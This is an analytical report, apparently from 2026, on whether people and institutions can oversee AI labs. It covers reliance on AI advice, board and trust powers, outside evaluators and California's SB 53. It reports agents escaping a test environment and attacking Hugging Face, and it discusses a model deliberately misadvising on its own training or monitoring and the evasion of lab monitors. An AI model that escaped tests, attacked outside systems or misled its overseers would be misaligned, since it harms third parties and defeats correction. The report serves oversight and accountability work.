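These shares follow from the counts and differences that Yan reports. People who judged every action still let through about two in five of the ones they should have stopped. In the group with rules, people personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They faced about 11 prompts, compared with 18 for the people who judged every action, but having fewer prompts did not make them stricter. A lab that lists what its agents may do faces the same choice, and it should write "never" for any limit it wants to hold.

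Yan's participants were not specialists, but familiarity with agents does not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 participants each. In the first, employees of a large technology company, all familiar with agents, used one for everyday web tasks. When the task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer.

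In the last study, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent had followed a reasonable process. A well-written memo for a go or no-go meeting also gives the impression of a reasonable process.

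Professional expertise helps more, though a convincing presentation can undo much of the benefit. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that AI advice raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 71 to 83 per cent. When physicians thought a citation supported the advice, those who had started with a wrong answer accepted correct advice 77 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent without such support. But those who had started with the right answer resisted wrong advice only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent without such support. Because the physicians judged the citations themselves, some of the advice they considered supported may have been more persuasive for other reasons.

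*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists used an AI that was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Harm from adopting a wrong AI answer, strictly defined, occurred in 12 of those 120, or one in ten. The rate across all observations was only 0.2 per cent, partly because the AI was rarely wrong. The pathologists still did far better than the physicians did when a citation backed the wrong answer. One likely reason is that a pathologist can examine the tissue, whereas an executive may have only the memo.

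These experiments are more informative about expertise than about time pressure. A lab could measure how time pressure affects its own staff by giving some reviewers half an hour and others a day to review the same flawed memo. If both groups miss the flaw, the reviewers need better access to the evidence more than extra time.

### Tests a lab could run

The easiest test is to have the person who will sign record her decision before she sees the AI's judgement, along with how confident she is and which result would change her mind. After a few dozen decisions, the lab can take the cases where she and the AI first disagreed and count how often she switched and who was right. It should count good and bad switches separately, as the physician study did. Asking people first need not make them less accurate. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial in which AI improved doctors'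 diagnoses both when it gave the first opinion and when it gave the second.

This test is misleading if the AI wrote the summary she reads before making her first judgement. Her answer looks independent, but the AI has already chosen the information she based it on. The lab should give her raw results or a summary someone else wrote. She may also write down what she expects the AI to recommend, to avoid looking foolish later.

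A lab can also plant proposals it knows are bad and see whether reviewers stop them. Epoch AI's experiment offers examples of realistic faults, such as a gain that came from repeating runs, or an old method presented as new. Someone outside the approval chain should keep a list of the planted proposals and withdraw each one before anyone acts on it. The lab needs many of them, because even if reviewers catch all of 20 planted faults, they could still be missing up to 14 per cent of such faults, at 95 per cent confidence.

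Obvious planted faults make reviewers look better than they are. Staff who know that the lab is planting proposals may read more carefully than usual, or protect themselves by rejecting anything odd, so the lab should also count the sound proposals they reject. Faults that people invent may be easier to spot than the mistakes of a very capable model, especially a deceptive one.

The overturn rate, or how often people reject or substantially change a recommendation, is easy to track and hard to interpret. Take 200 recommendations of which four are bad:

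| Reviewer | Bad ones stopped | Sound ones rejected | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks carefully | 4 | 0 | 2% |
| Rejects a few at random | 0 | 4 | 2% |
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The careful reviewer and the random one have the same overturn rate. If all 200 recommendations had been sound, the careful reviewer would have overturned none, just like the reviewer who signs everything. A low overturn rate can therefore mean that the advice was good, and a higher one can mean that people are making changes for show.

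The reasons for reversals are more useful than how often they happen. If reviewers often change the schedule or the wording but never question the evidence, they probably aren't checking it. Almost no reversals would be unsurprising for bug fixes that automated tests have already confirmed. But experts often disagree about which research projects to choose, so a lab should ask why its leaders nearly always agree with the AI on those choices.

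A lab can test whether the recommendation itself drives the decision by replaying old decisions with altered memos. One group of reviewers gets the original memo, and another gets the same evidence with the recommendation reversed. If most of the votes reverse too, the reviewers are following the recommendation and paying little attention to the evidence. The weakness of a replay is that its outcome has no consequences, so some reviewers will read less carefully than they would for a real launch. Others will read more carefully because they know they are being studied.

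### When accepting the advice is reasonable

A lab could reply that people should accept good advice, and that refusing it to prove one's independence is vanity. This is a strong reply. Judging by TasteVal's results, a researcher who replaced Opus 5.5's choice of experiments with her own would usually waste compute. Adding a person to a decision also doesn't automatically improve it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two did alone.

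Whether checking is worthwhile depends on which mistakes matter most. Suppose a model recommends going ahead 1,000 times and is wrong 50 times. A manager who always accepts makes 50 mistakes. Another manager checks, and catches half of the bad recommendations but also blocks 2 per cent of the good ones, so she makes 25 bad approvals and causes 19 needless delays, or 44 mistakes in total. For routine experiments, that small improvement probably isn't worth her time. Checking is worthwhile for the release of a dangerous model, because it halves the number of bad approvals, and a needless delay does much less harm than a bad approval.

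Whether a manager has delegated soundly or lost control depends on what would happen if the advice got worse. A manager who has delegated well chose which decisions to hand over and set the aims the advice should serve. She has independent evidence of the adviser's record and would notice a decline in time to act. She can take the decisions back, which requires people who still know how to make them. If she cannot tell good advice from bad, or cannot manage without it, she has lost control even if every recommendation so far has been excellent.

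A lab could test whether human approval is a real decision by replacing the model with a weaker one for a batch of low-stakes decisions, without telling the reviewers, and measuring how long they take to notice. It could also make a few decisions each quarter without any AI advice, to find out whether its staff can still do so. Quick detection in the first test would be only partly reassuring, because a weaker model's mistakes may be easier to spot than those of a strong model with aims of its own.

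That possibility also limits how much trust a good record can justify. A model could advise well on a thousand experiments and badly on the one decision that affects its own training, monitoring or release. People could not predict this from its record on the experiments, so for decisions of that kind they need some evidence that the model did not select or summarise.

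## Boards, trusts and employees that can challenge management

Somebody needs to be able to overrule an executive who relies too heavily on a model's advice or is too keen to launch a product. At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company has that power. At Anthropic, an independent trust helps to choose most of the directors. Employees have less formal power, but they often see the evidence first. How much any of these groups can do depends on what they know, what they can order, who can replace them and whether others will accept their decisions. In 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days after most employees threatened to leave.

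### The removal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the whole company and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with directors. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days he had agreed to return, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair (Observer, *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health*, 2026).

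The board had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but it lost the dispute because the company was worth little without its staff and the directors could not make them stay. The board had also given so few reasons for the dismissal that employees and investors had little basis for taking its side. In this position, a board's formal authority over the chief executive has little effect if the people who would have to carry on without him refuse to do so.

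Dismissing a chief executive is the most drastic thing a board can do, and smaller powers are easier to use. Hardly anyone would resign because a committee delayed a release by two weeks to see the results of another test. A committee that often asks for such delays also builds a record it can cite in a larger dispute.

### How the OpenAI Foundation controls the company

The 2023 crisis set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but changed its plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California objected. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. The foundation owns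 only about a quarter of the company, but a special class of shares lets it appoint and remove directors.

Under the conditions listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity when they decide safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board and oversees how the whole enterprise develops and deploys models. It can require safeguards and can halt a release that the chief executive has approved, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

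The California Attorney General's (2025) agreement with OpenAI adds a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get, plus any other safety information they get. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee.

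Kolter's guaranteed access covers only information that has reached the company's directors. If a team notices that agents are escaping a test environment and tells nobody senior, he won't automatically find out. The committee can ask questions as part of its oversight, but it has to know what to ask about.

The approval right may also not cover internal tests, which is where the Hugging Face attack happened. The agreements explicitly allow the committee to halt releases. The committee's remit also includes "model development", so its approval right plausibly covers dangerous tests too. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions count as safety and security.

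The Foundation's board set out the committee's authority in September 2024, and it must notify the California attorney general before materially changing that authority. It must also give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission for the company, or a reduction in its own power to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. These terms prevent OpenAI from quietly dismantling the structure, but they do much less to ensure that the committee uses its power.

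Material changes to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also go to the committee "for oversight". The Safety Advisory Group, executives, and several senior safety, security and legal staff can propose changes, and the legal department runs the process. The framework does not specify whether the committee must approve the changes.

### What the committee has done

When the attorneys general announced the terms, Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory". He said there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

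In May 2026 Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had formally requested a delay to a model twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back. Testimony in court is better evidence than a press statement, and it shows that the committee does more than receive reports. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance may mean that management respects the committee, or that the delays mattered little to the company.

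The testimony appears in a report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign whose September report came from lawyers and policy staff at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. They checked 20 of the restructuring terms against the public record:

| Their finding | Number of terms |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
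| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 |

OpenAI keeps so many of the relevant documents and meetings private that compliance had to be presumed for more terms than could be confirmed. The three potential breaches concern the duty to consider only the mission on safety issues, the resources the company gives the Foundation, and the independence of the company's directors.

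Not For Private Gain's main example was the Hugging Face incident. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. Not For Private Gain argued that these events cast doubt on whether OpenAI was putting the mission first, and asked it to disclose what the committee had known. Disclosure would show whether the committee had used poor judgement in accepting the tests despite the warnings, or had lacked access to information about them.

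The report also criticised OpenAI for having only one director, Kolter, who sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation announced a second such director, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

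This clearly met Delaware's condition, which required two such directors within a year. California's version called for "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit, in addition to Kolter. OpenAI's *Our structure* had similarly described a Foundation director who would "transition" to serving only there. Both passages could mean that an existing director had to leave the company's board, which nobody did. *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of the agreement's first year, nevertheless accepted that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, but called it "the bare minimum" because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

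OpenAI says the boards overlap "to avoid fragmented governance", which is reasonable up to a point. Two separate boards could give management conflicting instructions, and directors who know the business can ask better questions. But Altman is one of the nine, so he helps run the body that is supposed to supervise him. Before Christiano joined, six of the ten Foundation directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, according to Not For Private Gain. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and the two directors who joined in July run companies that are OpenAI customers. The company's board decides which of its own members count as independent.

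In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He announced claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, not breach of the 2025 agreement. OpenAI's reply, reported in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), also answers some of the campaigners' complaints about the incident. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson, said that the company had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. He added that every major lab faces the same problem. The reported reply does not address what the Foundation's committee knew before the attack.

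### Who advises the directors

The Safety and Security Committee's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. At the trial, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit employed anyone to do AI safety research. He replied that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". The question was about research, so his answer may mean less than the critics think, but it is an odd way to describe a body whose committee can overrule the company on safety.

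Staffing matters because a committee without its own advisers depends on the people it oversees for almost everything it knows. Suppose management's briefings mention eight in ten serious problems. A committee that reads only the briefings misses the other two. If its own staff independently find half of all serious problems, it misses only one in ten. Even expert advisers don't reduce the number missed if they also work only from the briefings, though they can help the committee understand the problems mentioned there.

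Christiano brings expertise and has been frank about the danger. On the day he joined, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Based on his own beliefs rather than a model, he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. Having said this publicly, he would find it hard to approve a weak safety case without explanation. But he can't read every log himself, and he also advises a US government centre that tests AI models, where he has to recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

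The committee also depends on the company's own testers, so a reorganisation can affect oversight even if the written rules stay the same. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models had dangerous capabilities. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team. OpenAI denied this and described a new reporting line. *OpenAI Report Card* treats the dissolution as a fact and places it just before the Hugging Face attack. It counts Preparedness as the fourth safety-focused team OpenAI had dissolved in about two years, after Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment.

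The two accounts may describe the same change, since people can keep their jobs while their team loses its own leader and budget. Whether OpenAI "dissolved" the team matters less than who now decides what the testers investigate, who sets their pay, and whether they can send bad results to the Safety Advisory Group without their manager's permission. A tester who reports to the head of a product launch has a reason to describe an ambiguous result favourably, so the summary that reaches the directors will contain less doubt. But a new reporting line could help if it puts testers closer to the researchers who train the models and gives them earlier access.

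OpenAI could largely settle the dispute by publishing its organisation chart and the number of people doing this work before and after the change. The May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework lets the Head of Preparedness, among others, propose changes to it. If OpenAI has abolished that post, it has also removed one of the few safety specialists with an explicit right to do so.

### Anthropic's trust before and after the stock listing

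Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is independent of the company and has places for five trustees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the arrangements are meant to insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trust holds a special Class T share, which pays nothing but lets the trust elect and remove directors. Anthropic described the original plan in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Under that plan, the trust would first choose one of five directors, then two, and eventually three.

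By October 2026 Anthropic's board had seven seats, and the trust could fill four of them, a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out that one of the four was vacant and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. The trust had therefore elected only three of the six sitting directors, and if they had disagreed with the other three, Amodei would have decided.

Anthropic set out a new structure for its November stock market listing in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The seven founders control a company called Founder LLC, whose single share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Ordinary investors share the rest. The trust still elects a majority of the board in formal terms, but Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure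 and Public Benefit Trust* describes an important limit on the seventh seat:

| | October 2026 | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Seats the trust fills alone | 4, one of them vacant | 3 |
| Seats other shareholders fill | 3 | 3, with the founders holding most votes |
| Seats that need both sides | None | 1, which the trust nominates and the board's nominating committee must accept |

Head Topics expects the founders to control the nominating committee. One of its members is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. A listed company would normally need independent directors on that committee. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power to elect most of the board makes the company a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) explains. The trust's power is supposed to check the founders, but this exemption lets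 one of them help vet the director with the potentially decisive vote.

The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. It would have to elect directors willing to do so. On a full board of seven, its three directors would need one more vote, most likely from the seventh director, whom both sides had accepted. The founders cannot remove the trust's three directors on their own either. This design is reasonable if the seventh director is independent, but poor if the founders can reject candidates until a friend is proposed.

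Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. Anthropic's staff would then have a formal role in the kind of dispute that OpenAI's staff settled in 2023 by threatening to leave. He also thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The members' backgrounds give this view some support. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, comes from global health. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both of them, so they owe the founders less than they might otherwise. However, OpenAI's committee has much more technical knowledge of AI.

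The directors' legal duties differ too. OpenAI's directors must set aside shareholders' financial interests when they decide about safety. Anthropic's must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and its public benefit purpose, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. An Anthropic director can therefore legally vote to delay a profitable release, or to go ahead with it after honestly weighing the risk. Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports.

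The trust chooses directors and also has some power over risk reports. Both the trust and the board must approve a report when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. On 29 April 2026 Anthropic let the trust request an outside review of any risk report and approve the reviewers the company selects, and promised it regular briefings. A review is useful because trustees who are uneasy about a report can get a second opinion before they consider replacing directors. But Anthropic chooses the candidates, so the trustees may only be able to reject names until the company offers someone they trust.

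The trust has used its power to elect directors. It is not publicly known to have removed one, refused to approve a risk report or demanded a review against management's wishes. That may be because management has done nothing the trustees seriously opposed, or because management adjusts its plans before they have to object. The trust agreement is private, so outsiders can't check how shareholders might amend or end it. Head Topics quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, who thinks the trust can hold Anthropic accountable on AI safety only up to a point.

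### Google DeepMind's internal checks

Google DeepMind has no known equivalent of the Foundation's committee or Anthropic's trust. It belongs to Alphabet, which *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) describes as a traditional for-profit corporation. DeepMind's safety councils can find a safety case inadequate, but they are part of the company they are supposed to restrain. If Google's executives pressed a council to reverse its finding, the members would have no separate legal duty to cite and no outside body to appeal to. Alphabet's board could intervene, but it has no special mandate to put safety first.

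Lévesque compared the three companies and concluded that structure makes little difference, because all of them resolve conflicts in favour of financial interests. This is too strong, since OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic held back Mythos. But as far as anyone outside knows, management made both decisions. The delays Kolter described are the only publicly known cases at these companies in which a separate oversight body held up a model, so there is still very little evidence that such bodies can stop executives who want to go ahead.

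### What employees can do

Employees can challenge management only if they can see what it is deciding. OpenAI's staff can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and full-time staff at Anthropic get the unredacted safety roadmap. An engineer with this information may be the first to notice that a public claim does not match the test results. She then needs to be able to report the problem to someone who is not responsible for it.

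In October 2024 Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches of its safety framework to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. The route to the board is essential because the officer also approves releases. In March 2026 the company published an updated policy on reporting and retaliation, which it had given to staff in February. The update added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Many employees will be unsure whether what they have seen breaks a rule, and will find it much easier to ask than to make an accusation.

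OpenAI also has a policy for raising concerns, and its Frontier Governance Framework lists employee reports among the ways it may learn of a safety incident. Until May 2024, the company asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped these terms after the press reported them. A promise not to retaliate has to cover former employees too, because they are often the most willing to speak. Whistleblower laws give some employees further protection.

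Anonymous reporting protects employees less when few people have access to the system they are reporting on. Only a few people at OpenAI could use the research model that attacked Hugging Face, so a manager who received an anonymous complaint about it could have guessed who sent it. Strict access controls are good for security, but they make reporting riskier for the people with the most important information. One remedy is to send such reports to someone outside the company's management, who can ask for the evidence without revealing that anyone complained.

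Employees can also resign in protest. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, did so in September 2026 to draw attention to what he saw as reckless AI development, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). A resignation attracts attention and shows that the person is sincere, but it can be used only once, and it leaves the lab with one fewer critic who can see its internal results. Employees have much more influence as a group. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used that influence to defeat the board and bring back the chief executive, so employees will not necessarily side with the people overseeing management.

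Reporting channels such as anonymous hotlines help only when the people who know the facts think them serious enough to report. They would not necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the responders who knew of the warnings thought the tests could continue. A rule that every escape from a test environment must be reported to the Safety and Security Committee would not depend on the responders' judgement. The committee would need its own staff to read the reports and tell the directors which ones justify stopping the work.

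## Outside evaluators, regulators and the law

Boards, trusts and the public learn most of what they know about a lab from its own staff. Outsiders can check whether a procedure for making a decision exists, whether staff followed it, and whether the decision was right. Suppose a lab's policy requires a safety group to review every model before staff use it. Anyone can read the policy, but an outsider needs minutes, dates and access logs to find out whether the group met in time and saw the bad results as well as the good ones. To judge whether the group should have approved the model, an outsider needs the raw results or the model itself, and enough expertise to disagree with the people who built it.

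Most laws on frontier AI concern procedures, and a lab can follow its procedure exactly and still make a bad decision. Outside evaluators mainly try to judge the risk itself. Hardly any outsider, whether evaluator or regulator, can stop a lab from going ahead with what it has decided to do.

### METR's access at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had begun working as embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to a lab employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic therefore shows the material to outsiders and lets them publish their conclusions. The evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

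Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material.

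Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also plans an intermediate level, at which evaluators would see more and could publish without approval. Anthropic decides which level each evaluator gets. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

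With this access, METR can check whether staff followed a procedure and judge for itself whether a decision was right. It can also look at training and internal use long before a release. Research priorities are harder for METR to examine, because the risk assessment teams don't divide up the chips. Even if METR sees how Anthropic divides them, the public may not, since the company gives compute as an example of commercially sensitive information.

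### What METR concluded about Anthropic's risk reports

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for some time before it got this access. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger from automated research. Anthropic planned changes, and METR published its original review, an updated one and a list of the differences, so readers can see how the company's response changed METR's assessment. The review had no legal force, but it led Anthropic to improve its argument.

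The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), dealt with the risk that Anthropic's models would pursue aims of their own in important work. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its July models low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

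A risk that is low because models have limited abilities stays low only until they improve. Someone deciding whether to train the next model therefore could not assume the same low risk, even if the safeguards stayed the same. METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but rejected much of its argument, and that disagreement is the more useful part of the review.

This was a light review by METR's standards. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. The terms of the review, which predated the October announcement, let the company veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They could test the company's reasoning against the evidence it chose to present but could not look for evidence it had missed.

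METR had much better access for its next review. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A safety framework leaves the company to judge whether a threshold has been reached, and here an outside reviewer questioned that judgement.

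In a companion study, METR examined internal Anthropic data for about 11 weeks, interviewed staff, and estimated that the company's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reported that the interval around the estimate was about 1.3 to 3 times the pace in the baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025. If progress in the baseline period was at least as fast as from 2018 to 2024, a true doubling would meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research, but an increase of 1.3 times might not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the study as her colleagues' work, thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

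Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the details from competitors, but it does not explain why a government body bound to secrecy should not see them.

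### OpenAI's four assessors

In September Altman promised that independent evaluators would have employee-like access at OpenAI too. The agreements that the company announced on 16 November are narrower. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work of the four organisations:

| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
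| METR | Alignment and monitoring, in two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest RL run |
| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's alignment tests after training |
| Goodfire | The inside of models during training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's part is the most closely related to the decision to scale. It probably covers the run that OpenAI held back until 28 August, so METR can judge whether the restart was wise but had no chance to delay it. Its assessments could still influence the next large run if they come out before OpenAI approves that run.

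Apollo has published the most detail about its terms, which thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes at length. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI may also withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

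Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule matters most for finding out who made a decision, because accounts of who objected and who overruled them often exist only in people's memories. It has less effect on evidence such as test scores and logs. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that she asked her manager to stop a run and got no answer. If nobody wrote this down, OpenAI can decline to confirm it, and Apollo can then report only that the company declined and how this limits its conclusions.

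Employees may also find it hard to raise problems that the assessors did not know to ask about. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone OpenAI has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

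OpenAI's caution about Slack is understandable, since the messages contain a lot about staff, customers and products that is unrelated to safety. But they would have been one of the best places to find out what people knew in June about the agents that later attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI could partly address its concern by letting assessors search only the channels used by the teams that run and monitor tests.

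Narrow assignments can still produce useful findings, such as weaknesses in a lab's monitoring that a policy document would not reveal. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March had also found several.

METR argues that evaluators should assess a whole company at regular intervals, because testing one model just before its release misses what happens earlier. Regular assessments also make it harder for a lab to avoid scrutiny by keeping a dangerous model in-house, and evaluators don't have to work against a launch date. METR tried this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most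 capable internal models, including the reasoning they write before acting. However, the companies took part voluntarily and approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must:

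- publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year
- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and the part outside evaluators played
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets
- report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury
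- provide an anonymous channel for employees who work on these risks, tell those who use it every month how the inquiry is going, and not punish them for reporting serious dangers or breaches of the Act

The framework must explain how the company uses its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. It must also describe the internal governance that ensures staff apply the framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to follow the framework or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

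SB 53 therefore lets the state check that a procedure exists and punish a company that ignores it. The law covers internal use, which many earlier proposals about AI releases did not. It does not cover research priorities or require permission to start a training run. It also does not set a level of risk that a framework must rule out, so a company can comply by following a weak framework.

This gives companies a reason to promise less in the document that the law enforces. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode made this complaint about Anthropic, which has a "frontier compliance framework" separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin said the framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. OpenAI's equivalent, the Frontier Governance Framework, covers internal models only in some cases. Breaking a stricter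 voluntary policy may carry no penalty, so anyone checking compliance needs to know which document the company has designated for legal purposes.

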